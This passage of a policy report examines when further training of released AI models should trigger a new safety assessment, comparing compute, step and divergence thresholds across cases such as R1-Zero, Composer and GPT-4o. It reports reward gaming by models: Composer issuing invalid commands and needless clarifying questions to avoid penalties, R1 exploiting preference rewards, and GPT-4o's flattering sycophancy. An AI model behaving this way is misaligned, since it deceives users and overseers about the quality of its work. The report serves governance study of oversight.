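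Forgetting matters for a safety assessment because a model could lose its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, though Shenfeld and colleagues did not test refusals. They also did not propose KL as a measure of capability gain, and their results count against using it as one. RL matched fine-tuning's accuracy on the new task with a much smaller KL divergence, so a KL threshold could flag the fine-tuned model but not an RL-trained model that had gained just as much.

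An average can also hide a few important changes. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RL left the two models' predictions nearly identical at more than 80% of token positions, and at up to 98%, even though performance differed significantly. The experiment that swapped tokens between two models suggests that a few percent of positions can account for most of a gain. A developer should therefore look at the largest divergences as well as the mean.

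The direction of the comparison also matters. Suppose the old model would give a dangerous answer once in a million attempts and the new one would give it once in ten. If we treat the answer as a single choice, forward KL is only 0.11, because it weights each outcome by how often the old model produced it. Reverse KL is 1.06, because it weights each outcome by how often the new model produces it. Reverse KL predicted forgetting slightly less well in the image experiment, but it seems better suited to detecting behaviour that used to be rare.

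Either version of the divergence takes little compute to measure. For the 70-billion-parameter model, generating a million tokens with one version of the model and scoring them with the other would take about as much compute as one minute of routine training. The developer could include prompts on biology, hacking and other dangerous subjects without having to grade the answers. Divergence is therefore a reasonable short automated check, and it could detect an update that trained only 13 parameters or used only 1,000 examples. But a new writing style can also cause a large divergence, so the check would produce false alarms, and nobody has established what value should trigger a full assessment.

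### One model with thousands of adapters

All these measures compare one old model with one new one, but adapters make it practical to run many versions at once. When requests for different adapters arrive together, the server runs the shared base model on the whole batch and adds each request's adapter calculation separately (*InfiniLoRA*, 2026). According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), companies deploy thousands of specialized models this way. *Scute* (2026) fits adapters for 1,024 customers on a single GPU, using adapter types even smaller than LoRA.

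Suppose 2,000 customers each train an adapter for the 70-billion-parameter model on the equivalent of the 1,000 examples, using 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. Each adapter is far below a threshold of 10²² FLOP, but the developer would exceed the threshold if it added them together, because the total is 1.4 × 10²² FLOP.

| What the developer counts | FLOP | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each adapter separately | 7 × 10¹⁸ | None reaches the threshold |
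| The largest adapter | 7 × 10¹⁸ | Below the threshold |
| The sum of all adapters | 1.4 × 10²² | Above the threshold |

Adding up the compute from all fine-tuning runs overstates how much any one version of the model has changed, because each request normally goes through the base model and only one adapter. For each version in use, the developer should instead add the compute used to train the base model since its last full assessment to the compute used to train that version's adapter, or adapters if it combines several. The largest of these totals is the most additional training, in FLOP, that any version in use has received.

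But the number of adapters also matters, because each one could release a dangerous ability. If each had a 0.1% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of the 2,000 did would be about 86%. Assessing only the largest adapter would miss most of that risk, especially since the amount of training is a poor guide to which adapter is dangerous.

Fully assessing all 2,000 adapters would be impractical, so the developer needs a quick test for each one and closer checks on a sample. Adapters for sensitive subjects, and those whose answers diverge most from the base model's on dangerous prompts, seem better candidates for the sample than the most popular ones. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) finds that use is very uneven, which would make sampling by popularity convenient, but someone who trains an adapter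 for a harmful purpose may be its only user.

An adapter adds the same γBA to any W, so when the developer retrains the base model and keeps the old adapters, it creates 2,000 combinations that nobody has tested. At Cursor's pace of one new version every five hours, that would be almost 10,000 combinations a day.

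## Released models and services that are retrained in use

In an experiment, researchers can hold everything but the training fixed. Companies that release models seldom do, and few publish both how much further training a model received and how much it improved, though DeepSeek has published more than most.

### R1-Zero and R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models trained from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning (RL), on problems whose answers a program could check. R1 went through alternating rounds of fine-tuning and RL. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the GPU-hours for both models, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives them for the base model and for V3, the ordinary chat model DeepSeek made from it.

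| Training | GPU-hours | Share of base model | AIME 2024 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2,783,000 | 100% | 15.6% |
| V3's post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% | 39.2% |
| R1-Zero's RL | 101,000 | 3.6% | 77.9% |
| R1's fine-tuning and RL, including data | 46,000 | 1.7% | 79.8% |

R1-Zero's score on the mathematics exam rose by 62 points after training that used 3.6% as many GPU-hours as the base model's. V3's post-training appears to have needed even less compute, at 5,000 GPU-hours, but part of it consisted of learning from the outputs of R1-series models, and that figure excludes the training of those models.

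R1-Zero's share was probably smaller when measured in FLOP. Shen and colleagues count 10N operations per token for RL, where N is the number of active parameters, here 37 billion. R1-Zero made 512 attempts in each of its 10,400 steps. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, the total would be about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.4% of the base model's 3.3 × 10²⁴. This leaves out attention, which adds a good deal at these lengths. Epoch AI and Erben and colleagues both put R1's reasoning training at about 20%. That looks several times too high, since R1-Zero and R1 together took 5.3% of the base model's GPU-hours, according to the published figures. If so, DeepSeek got more capability per unit of compute than those estimates implied.

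R1-Zero improved unevenly. Guo and colleagues report a marked jump at step 8,200, when they doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, which fits the effect of length limits on RL curves. On a separate set of mathematics problems, R1-Zero's accuracy on the easier problems quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest kept rising, from about 55% to 90%. An evaluator who used only easy problems would have concluded early in the run that the model had stopped improving.

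R1's scores after each stage make it even harder to match compute with capability. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests, and Aider-Polyglot measures code editing in several languages.

| Stage of R1's training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 50.1% | 6.7% |
| RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 55.8% | 25.6% |
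| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| Final RL, 1,700 steps | 79.8% | 87.6% | 53.3% |

A few thousand examples produced most of the base model's improvement on AIME, much as the small-data experiments would predict. In the third stage, DeepSeek went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on solutions sampled from the RL-trained version and filtered for correctness. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, so two or three passes took less than 0.1% of the FLOP used to train the base model. The resulting model did better on AIME than the RL-trained version, even though its own weights had not been trained with RL. A log of updates to the final model's own weights would omit the RL run that produced its reasoning examples.

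The last 1,700 training steps raised the model's AIME score by less than two points and its AlpacaEval score by 25 points. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the final 400 of those steps, because the model learned to exploit these rewards when trained on them for longer. In one run where this happened, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

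### How large post-training has become

Post-training grew quickly relative to pretraining in DeepSeek's models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published eleven months after R1, puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost and reports that performance kept improving as the RL budget grew. Figures from other developers are scattered.

| Model | Published | Post-training relative to pretraining or base model | Measured in |
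|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | January 2025 | 5.3% | GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | Late 2025 | 0.6% | GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Late 2025 | 8.6% | GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Cost |
| EngGPT2 | March 2026 | 1.6%, or 0.6% in FLOP | GPU-hours and FLOP |
| Composer 1.5 | 2026 | Over 100%, second-hand | Compute |

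Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the resources used at each stage of its development. The reasoning version and the ordinary chat version share a base model, but post-training the reasoning version used almost 14 times as many GPU-hours. During reinforcement learning, its answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and the processors that update the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time because the model was still generating answers.

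Because of that idle time, GPU-hours overstate how much computation RL involves. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training took 1.6% of the model's GPU-hours but only 0.6% of its FLOP. The shares differ because the hardware ran at well under 10% of its capacity. A developer with a 1% threshold would exceed it in GPU-hours but not in FLOP.

The figure for Composer 1.5, Cursor's coding model, deserves less weight than the rest because it comes secondhand from a marketing agency. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) attributes to Cursor the statement that RL took more compute than pretraining the base model had. If that is right, post-training is no longer a small addition to pretraining for at least one developer. SemiAnalysis, which analyses the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI developed o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series from the base model behind GPT-4o, and that post-training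 and RL alone drove 18 months of improvement. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses, which is consistent with this account.

### Almost a trillion tokens and no clear gain

DeepSeek made V3.2 by further pretraining an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and then post-training it. It wanted the extra pretraining to reduce the compute needed to process long texts by having each token attend to only 2,048 earlier tokens, chosen by a small added component called an indexer.

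DeepSeek first trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens. The rest of the network didn't yet use the indexer's choices, so the model's answers could not have changed. This stage used about 90 times as many tokens as the training that nearly doubled s1's AIME score. DeepSeek then trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on another 944 billion tokens, 6.4% as many as in V3's original pretraining. After the same post-training as its predecessor, the new model performed about as well on standard tests and in blind comparisons by users. It scored four points higher on one test of long documents.

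So further training of the model line used at least twice the FLOP of R1-Zero's RL, with hardly any visible gain. The training text had the same mix as before, and the learning rate was low. The flat scores may also hide two effects that cancelled out. A model that suddenly sees less of its context would normally do worse, and some of the training presumably made up for that.

DeepSeek also made an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a weaker penalty on long answers, RL on reasoning problems only, and extra material on mathematical proofs. On one set of competition problems, it scored 99.2%, compared with 92.5% for the official model, and used about 40% more tokens per answer. It also reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek had kept the official model's answers shorter to save money, so tests of that model alone would have understated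 what the same base model could do when trained with a different reward.

### A released model that another company kept training

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, worked with researchers from Imperial College London to continue training a released Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that this additional training used 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the European Commission's counting method. The final run lasted three weeks and cost less than $450,000. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, hasn't said how many tokens it used to train the original model, which has 17 billion active parameters. If it used the 36 trillion reported for the previous generation, the additional training took about an eighth of the original compute.

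The table compares three models: the original, a version called Snowdon that the researchers retrained to change its values, and the finished product, Thomson.

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Legal agent tasks | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Long context | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
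| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 |

Thomson gained 5.5 points on average, far less than R1-Zero gained on AIME from a smaller share of compute. This isn't surprising, because Qwen3.5 was already a reasoning model when Thomson Reuters got it, and an average over many tests moves less than a score on one. Chen and colleagues say they almost completely eliminated forgetting, but the coding and robustness scores suggest a little more forgetting than that.

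Snowdon is the more worrying case for anyone who relies on a single score. Its overall average, which excludes adversarial testing, rose by 0.6 points over the original, while its scores on adversarial testing and robustness fell by 17 and 24 points. Thomson recovered most of the loss. If those tests measure what their names suggest, a company that released Snowdon based on its average would have released a model considerably easier to misuse than the original.

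### Cursor's models

Cursor first used RL on live traffic for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, and then applied it to Composer. Jackson and colleagues say the method was highly effective for Tab but give no numbers.

Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions to what the model does, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up. These reactions usually come within an hour. Cursor works in five-hour cycles so that each round of data comes from the version it is training, or one very close to it. Individual reactions are a noisy guide to quality, so each update needs a large batch of them. Before each release, Cursor runs automatic tests that include its own benchmark, CursorBench.

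In live comparisons for Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many rounds of training produced them, so nobody outside Cursor can calculate the gain per token.

Cursor has been unusually open about what went wrong in training Composer. It originally dropped examples from training if Composer issued an invalid tool command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid commands as failures.

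The other fault, which was harder to spot, involved the part of the reward that depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Such questions are sometimes appropriate, but the reward did nothing to discourage excessive ones, and the rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring that rate, and changed the reward. Both repairs changed the training recipe, so data from earlier rounds became a less reliable guide to later ones.

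Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users than in a simulation, because people who want working code complain when they don't get it. That seems right for faults that users notice and dislike. But these complaints give no protection against a gain in hacking skill, because most customers would never see it and many would welcome it.

Live RL also makes it unclear how much compute to count as training. In ordinary RL, the developer generates text in order to train on it, but Cursor's model generates text to serve paying customers, and the company then trains on it. A developer could reasonably treat generation as part of the service and count 6N operations per token, or treat it as part of training and count at least 8N.

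Frequent releases also limit how much testing each version can get. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), testing intermediate versions took a larger share of compute during post-training than before it, partly because reasoning models write long answers. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, with several runs at each stage, whereas Cursor has to fit data collection, training and testing into five hours.

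### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and expected this one to be fairly subtle. By the weekend it was clear that the new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

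OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several candidate improvements, including fresher data, better use of memory and of users' feedback, and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this reward favoured agreement. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish experiments that separate the causes.

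OpenAI had tested the combined model too. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

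The live comparison was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on users' approval to judge a model that had learned to seek that approval. This is also the main weakness in Cursor's argument. Programmers soon notice when code doesn't run, but people who enjoy being agreed with may not see a model's agreement as a fault.

OpenAI then concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed its process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the live comparison looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

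The update was small only in the sense that OpenAI expected little from it. The company published no step count, token count or FLOP figure, so the training may have been extensive. The update changed the model's behaviour, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it made the model more capable at anything dangerous, whereas a finding of that kind led OpenAI to pause an RL run in August 2026. There was no reason to expect tests of hacking or biology to flag the update, and OpenAI ran such tests only on models that might be at the frontier.

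The remedy depended on OpenAI running the model on its own servers. A developer that publishes its weights can post a corrected version but can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

### What developers leave out

Morrison and colleagues say that model developers report almost nothing about the costs of post-training, and describe their own stage-by-stage breakdown as the first. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that even DeepSeek first made R1's training cost public months after people had begun to download the model, in the supplement to the paper's *Nature* version.

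Published compute figures often cover different parts of training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, plots the scores of several models against their training compute and acknowledges that the comparison is uneven. The figure for its own model leaves out RL. The figure for one competitor counts only a single late stage of training, and the figure for another counts only one trillion tokens from the middle of training. For Qwen3.5, the report assumes the previous generation's token count. The estimate of Thomson's share above has to make the same assumption.

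Outsiders who know the GPU-hours still have to estimate what fraction of peak speed the processors reached. Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% for RL and 15% to 35% for pretraining and fine-tuning. On the H800 chips that DeepSeek used, 100,000 GPU-hours of RL could therefore be anywhere from 1.8 × 10²² to 7.1 × 10²² FLOP. Only the developer can measure the actual fraction, so a trigger set in FLOP would be hard to audit without access to the training logs.

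Testers can find it difficult even to tell which version of a model they are testing. OpenAI admitted that it didn't announce the April update in advance and that it explained too little in its release notes about what had changed. Chen and colleagues compared Thomson with commercial models that they could reach only through the developers' servers, so they could not rule out that a developer had routed requests between models or added its own instructions.

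The software around a model changes too. On BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts, V3.2 scored 51.4% when it ran out of context space on the longer searches and 67.6% when software managed its context. The weights were the same both times. Anyone who compares a live service before and after an update may therefore attribute a gain to training when it came from the software.

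## How each trigger would have performed on the recorded cases

Four cases cover most of the ways developers keep training their models. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned s1 on 1,000 examples, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a long run of RL, Cursor retrains Composer continuously, and DeepSeek continued the pretraining of V3.2 on 944 billion tokens. In the first two cases, mathematics scores rose so much that a similar rise in a dangerous skill would have made any earlier assessment out of date. V3.2's scores hardly changed, so a good trigger would not have prompted a reassessment.

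Cursor hasn't published how much it trains Composer, so the row for a daily-updated service uses the 70-billion-parameter worked example. The step trigger is set at 10,000 steps and the time trigger at six months from the last full assessment. The one-third rule applies here to everyone, although in EU law it covers only outside modifiers.

| Case | Raw compute doubles | One third of original compute | 4x effective compute | 10,000 steps | Every post-training phase | Six months |
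|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-example fine-tune (s1) | Misses | Misses | Cannot be computed; probably fires on mathematics | Misses (315 steps) | Fires | Fires late |
| R1-Zero | Misses | Misses | Cannot be computed exactly; probably fires on mathematics | Fires near the end of the run | Fires | Fires late |
| Daily-updated service | Fires after 41 years | Fires after 14 years | Cannot be computed | Fires every 40 days | Cannot be applied without a definition of a phase | Fires on schedule |
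| Long continuation of pretraining (V3.2) | Silent | Silent | Silent, since scores were flat | False alarm | False alarm | Fires on schedule |

The two raw-compute triggers would have missed both large gains. R1-Zero would have needed 9 to 14 times as much RL to reach one third of its base model's compute. The one possible exception is Composer 1.5, for which a doubling trigger would have fired if the second-hand report that its RL took more compute than pretraining is right.

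The step trigger catches R1-Zero only because that run happened to last 10,400 steps. It also fires for V3.2, which took more steps than R1-Zero and gained almost nothing. A developer could catch s1 by lowering the threshold to 300 steps, but the daily service would then need a full assessment every 29 hours.

Effective compute is the only measure in the table that could distinguish R1-Zero from V3.2, but only because someone tested both models. Applying it to s1 would also require a reference curve fitted to comparable models with known training compute. The phase rule triggers a reassessment immediately for both gains. The clock eventually triggers one for every gain, but if it had started when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it would have fired in June 2025, five months after R1-Zero's weights became public.

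### The threshold calculation

The model in the worked example was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. At 1 billion tokens a day, further training reaches one third of the original compute after 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. It equals the original compute after 15,000 days, or about 41 years. The small fine-tune processes 25 million tokens, so a threshold low enough to detect it would be reached 40 times a day during routine training.

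No intermediate threshold avoids both problems. If the developer trains on T tokens a day, a threshold of θ tokens triggers an assessment every θ/T days, and is sure to catch a separate fine-tune of m tokens only if θ is no larger than m. A developer that can manage only one full assessment a month needs a threshold of at least 30 billion tokens, 1,200 times the size of the small fine-tune. To catch the fine-tune and still assess only once a month, the developer would have to slow its routine training to about 830,000 tokens a day.

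These figures assume a constant pace and 6N FLOP per token. If all the routine training were RL at 10N, the model would reach one third after about 8 years and a doubling after 25. A developer that trained ten times as fast at 6N would reach one third in about 16 months, but the low threshold would fire 400 times a day.

The argument depends most on the assumption that a small, unusual dataset can matter more than the routine stream of training data. If the data, reward and method never changed, a developer could fit a scaling curve and use it to pick a sensible threshold.

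### Lower thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, derive a lower figure. They wanted to distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from retraining in disguise, so they looked for the smallest increase in compute that would produce a detectable improvement. They estimate that test loss has a standard deviation of about 1%, and so treat a 2% fall as the smallest that is statistically significant. If loss is proportional to C^−0.15, compute has to grow by a factor of

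0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

That is a 14.4% increase, which they rounded up to 15%. They proposed counting fine-tuning above this level towards the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's executive order.

The derivation is clear, but it describes additional pretraining rather than fine-tuning. It is also sensitive to the exponent. With the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same 2% fall would take 50% more compute. Pistillo and Villalobos also chart three families of models in which fine-tuning had a marked effect on test scores while using less than 10% of the original compute. They argue that such gains are mostly narrow and that fine-tuning rarely adds general capabilities, but even a narrow gain in a dangerous subject is enough to matter for a safety assessment.

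MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit post-training runs above an absolute limit of 10²³ FLOP (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). The table treats both figures as reassessment triggers, adds a 1% threshold, and applies all three to the four cases.

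| Further training | 1,000-example fine-tune | R1-Zero | Daily-updated service | V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of original compute | Misses | Misses | Fires after 6 years | Silent |
| 10²³ FLOP | Misses | Borderline | Fires every 8 months | False alarm |
| 1% of original compute | Misses | Fires about a third of the way through | Fires every 5 months | False alarm |

R1-Zero is borderline in the second row because its RL took at most about 8 × 10²² FLOP, not counting attention. The 1% threshold does best because it would trigger an assessment of R1-Zero well before training ends and two or three assessments a year for the daily service. But it still misses the small fine-tune, and V3.2 crosses it six times over without a visible gain.

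### The general case for counting compute

Counting training compute has advantages, which Heim and Koessler (2024) set out in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. A developer can estimate a run's compute before starting it and calculate it easily afterwards. A cloud provider can confirm the amount without seeing the model's design or data. If training methods stay the same, a developer can't reduce compute without weakening the model, but it may be able to change a benchmark score while leaving the model about as capable. Erben and colleagues rely on advance estimates of compute when they propose that companies notify regulators on committing resources to pretraining.

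All of this applies to further training too. The developer in the worked example knows five months ahead when it will cross 1%, so it can book outside evaluators and reserve computing time. With an automated test as the trigger, it would have no such notice. People can also argue for weeks about whether a test result is "material", but they have much less to argue about with a running total of FLOP once they agree what to count.

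Heim and Koessler nevertheless advised in 2024 against including fine-tuning, because the scaling laws of the time described only pretraining, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute, and measuring compute again for every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. They suggested testing enhanced versions periodically, and whenever one amounts to a new model family.

The first two reasons have weakened. Researchers have since fitted curves to RL scaling, although Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* still calls the data thin. V3.2's post-training cost more than 10% as much as its pretraining. The third reason still holds for the thousands of outsiders who adapt open models, but a company that retrains its own model already has the logs. Heim and Koessler's alternative, periodic testing, has held up better than their reasons for it because it doesn't require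 an assumption about how much capability each FLOP adds.

Their defence also concerns comparing different models, rather than deciding when to reassess one that keeps training. They say that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. These imperfections may not matter much when a regulator compares models whose compute differs a thousandfold, but when a single model receives 1% more training, differences in data and method can easily outweigh the effect of compute.

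Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute works even for comparing models. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from an average of 39% to 77%, and many of these models beat far larger ones. Hooker also notes that two models trained with the same FLOP get the same rating even if only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism neglects the limited use they propose for thresholds, which is only to decide who gets a closer look.

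That reply seems right for laws that must pick a few models out of thousands. Hooker's example of safety training still applies to reassessment, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove safeguards while adding almost nothing to the count.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts the wider literature into three camps: those who favour compute thresholds if regulators design them well, those who would avoid them, and those who would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk. The third position has a good deal of support in recent work. Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that needs a way to be updated. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, accepts thresholds as a pre-screen but finds that they don't govern what happens after training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pretraining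 compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, since RL and the compute used to run a model have both become more important.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training compute grows and methods improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter had assumed that its obligations would cover only 5 to 15 companies. A fixed budget for further training would have the same problem. If a developer's daily training compute grew fourfold each year, the rate at which Heim and Koessler find that pretraining compute has grown, a budget of 10²² FLOP that now lasts 24 days would last 6 days a year later and a day and a half the year after. Better methods are a reason to lower the budget instead, because each FLOP then changes the model more. The two trends don't obviously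 cancel out, so a developer would have to revise the budget regularly.

### Gains that need no training

Some improvements don't add to a model's training count. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates that running a model with ten times more compute helps about as much as using five times more compute in pretraining. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual compute could perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping well before that point.

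Ruiloba Portilla checked this against public test results and found that the plateaus persist. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at every level of running compute. On a science test, a model had to generate 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to match a model trained with ten times more compute. The post gives this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25x, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300. Training compute still limits what longer thinking can achieve, which helps the case for thresholds that compare models.

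A 14-fold increase in thinking time could improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training, with no change to the weights. Of the triggers in the first table, only elapsed time would then prompt a reassessment. The EU Code lets companies define triggers by the compute used to run a model and by the tools it can use, and a developer that relies on counts of training compute or updates needs at least one such trigger as well.

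### Ways around a count

A developer can reset the baseline by returning to older weights. DeepSeek did this with R1 for ordinary technical reasons, so the training history of R1's final weights leaves out the earlier RL run that produced its reasoning examples. The count should therefore include every run since the last full assessment that contributed weights or training data to the current model.

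A developer can avoid any limit that applies to each run separately by splitting training into smaller runs. Twelve runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP add up to more than 10²⁴ FLOP, though none of them crosses 10²³. Pistillo and Villalobos address this by counting fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". Adding up the compute is harder when several companies train the same model in turn. Hooker expects tallies to become less reliable as developers share models at different stages, and thinks it may be infeasible to trace decentralized training on hardware with many owners.

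Spreading a single run over many sites also makes outside checks harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers training across clusters that are each too small for governments to monitor. It suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, but concedes that competent adversaries might evade the providers' checks. The developer's own log would still show the full amount of compute, but a cloud provider could confirm only the share it supplied.

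Moving compute into data is the most effective route, and companies already do it for commercial reasons. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as pretraining the model. It also describes DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos report that distillation can reduce compute by up to 50x, and suggest that regulators allow for a reduction of up to about 10x when they calculate a distilled model's compute.

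*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would go further and count all the compute the developer uses upstream of the final system, including the training of a teacher model. That rule is sensible for ranking models by development cost, but it fails as a reassessment trigger because any use of a large teacher would exhaust the compute budget. A better trigger would count the compute that generates the data and call for a review the first time the developer uses a stronger teacher, whatever the amount.

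Ord describes a repeating version of this route. A developer gives a model extra thinking time, trains a new model to produce answers of the same quality without it, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether developers of language models run such a loop, but finds that the conditions for it exist, partly because the cost of running models has fallen so quickly. If the count excludes generation, it misses most of the compute used in each round.

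An auditor with access to the logs could add up the entries to detect a reset baseline or a split run. To detect a hidden teacher, the auditor would also need records of where the training data came from.

### Combining a count with tests and reviews

No single trigger handles all four cases, but three rules together might:

- A cumulative budget forces a full assessment when accumulated fine-tuning compute reaches a set level.
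- A short automated test runs before every release.
- A change in the data source, reward or training method prompts an immediate review.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, is a partial precedent. Besides its doubling and phase rules, it calls for light tests before a model gets new tools or more users, and for a full assessment when the model's capabilities or circumstances change materially. The draft is a template that leaves the developer to justify the trigger points, so it isn't evidence that they are the right ones. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* also mentions thresholds that combine compute and evaluation results as an option that deserves wider discussion.

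The short test has the most evidence behind it. The small-data experiments show that performance can change within a few hundred steps, too few to use up a budget large enough for routine training. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can run automatic tests before every release. But such tests can miss important changes. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and Snowdon's average score hid its losses in adversarial testing.

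Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A service that releases a version every five hours makes 1,752 releases a year. If the short test wrongly flags 1% of them, the developer faces about 18 unnecessary full assessments a year. It can avoid most of these by repeating the short test before starting a full assessment. If the two results are independent, both tests will wrongly flag the same release about once every six years.

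Repetition makes the test less sensitive, but a service that updates constantly gets more chances to notice a lasting change. Suppose each test detects a real change 80% of the time. Two in a row will detect it 64% of the time, and if the change persists, the developer will almost certainly find it within five releases, or about a day. (This works only for random errors. A test that leaves out the relevant skill will miss it every time.)

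The rule on changes in training would have triggered reviews of s1, whose makers introduced new data; R1-Zero, for which DeepSeek switched to RL; and the GPT-4o update, which added a reward based on users' ratings. It would have raised a false alarm for V3.2, which had a new attention method, and missed Composer's habit of asking needless questions, which developed while the reward stayed the same.

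Experiments give good support to the reasoning behind this rule, which is that a change of recipe can start a new scaling curve. The rule itself is a proposal, and its weak point is the definition of a change. A company that adjusts its data every day could trigger daily reviews, or avoid them by calling every adjustment routine. Hooker found a similar gap in the US executive order, which set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping such data below half of the total. A written list of approved data sources, rewards and methods would help, if using anything not on the list triggered a review.

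The budget has the least evidence behind it. None of the proposed figures, whether 15%, one third or 10²³ FLOP, comes from measurements of how dangerous capabilities change with further training. Heim and Koessler also argue that cruder measures should trigger cheaper requirements, and a full assessment is the most expensive response available. That objection would rule out the budget as the main trigger. As a backstop set at 1% of pretraining compute, the budget would require two or three assessments a year from the developer in the worked example, not many more than the six-month limit in the EU Code already requires.

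The budget is useful mainly when the pace of training changes. If the developer began to train ten times as fast, the 1% budget would trigger an assessment after 15 days, while a six-month clock would still take six months. The developer should therefore keep both and reassess the model when either one is reached.

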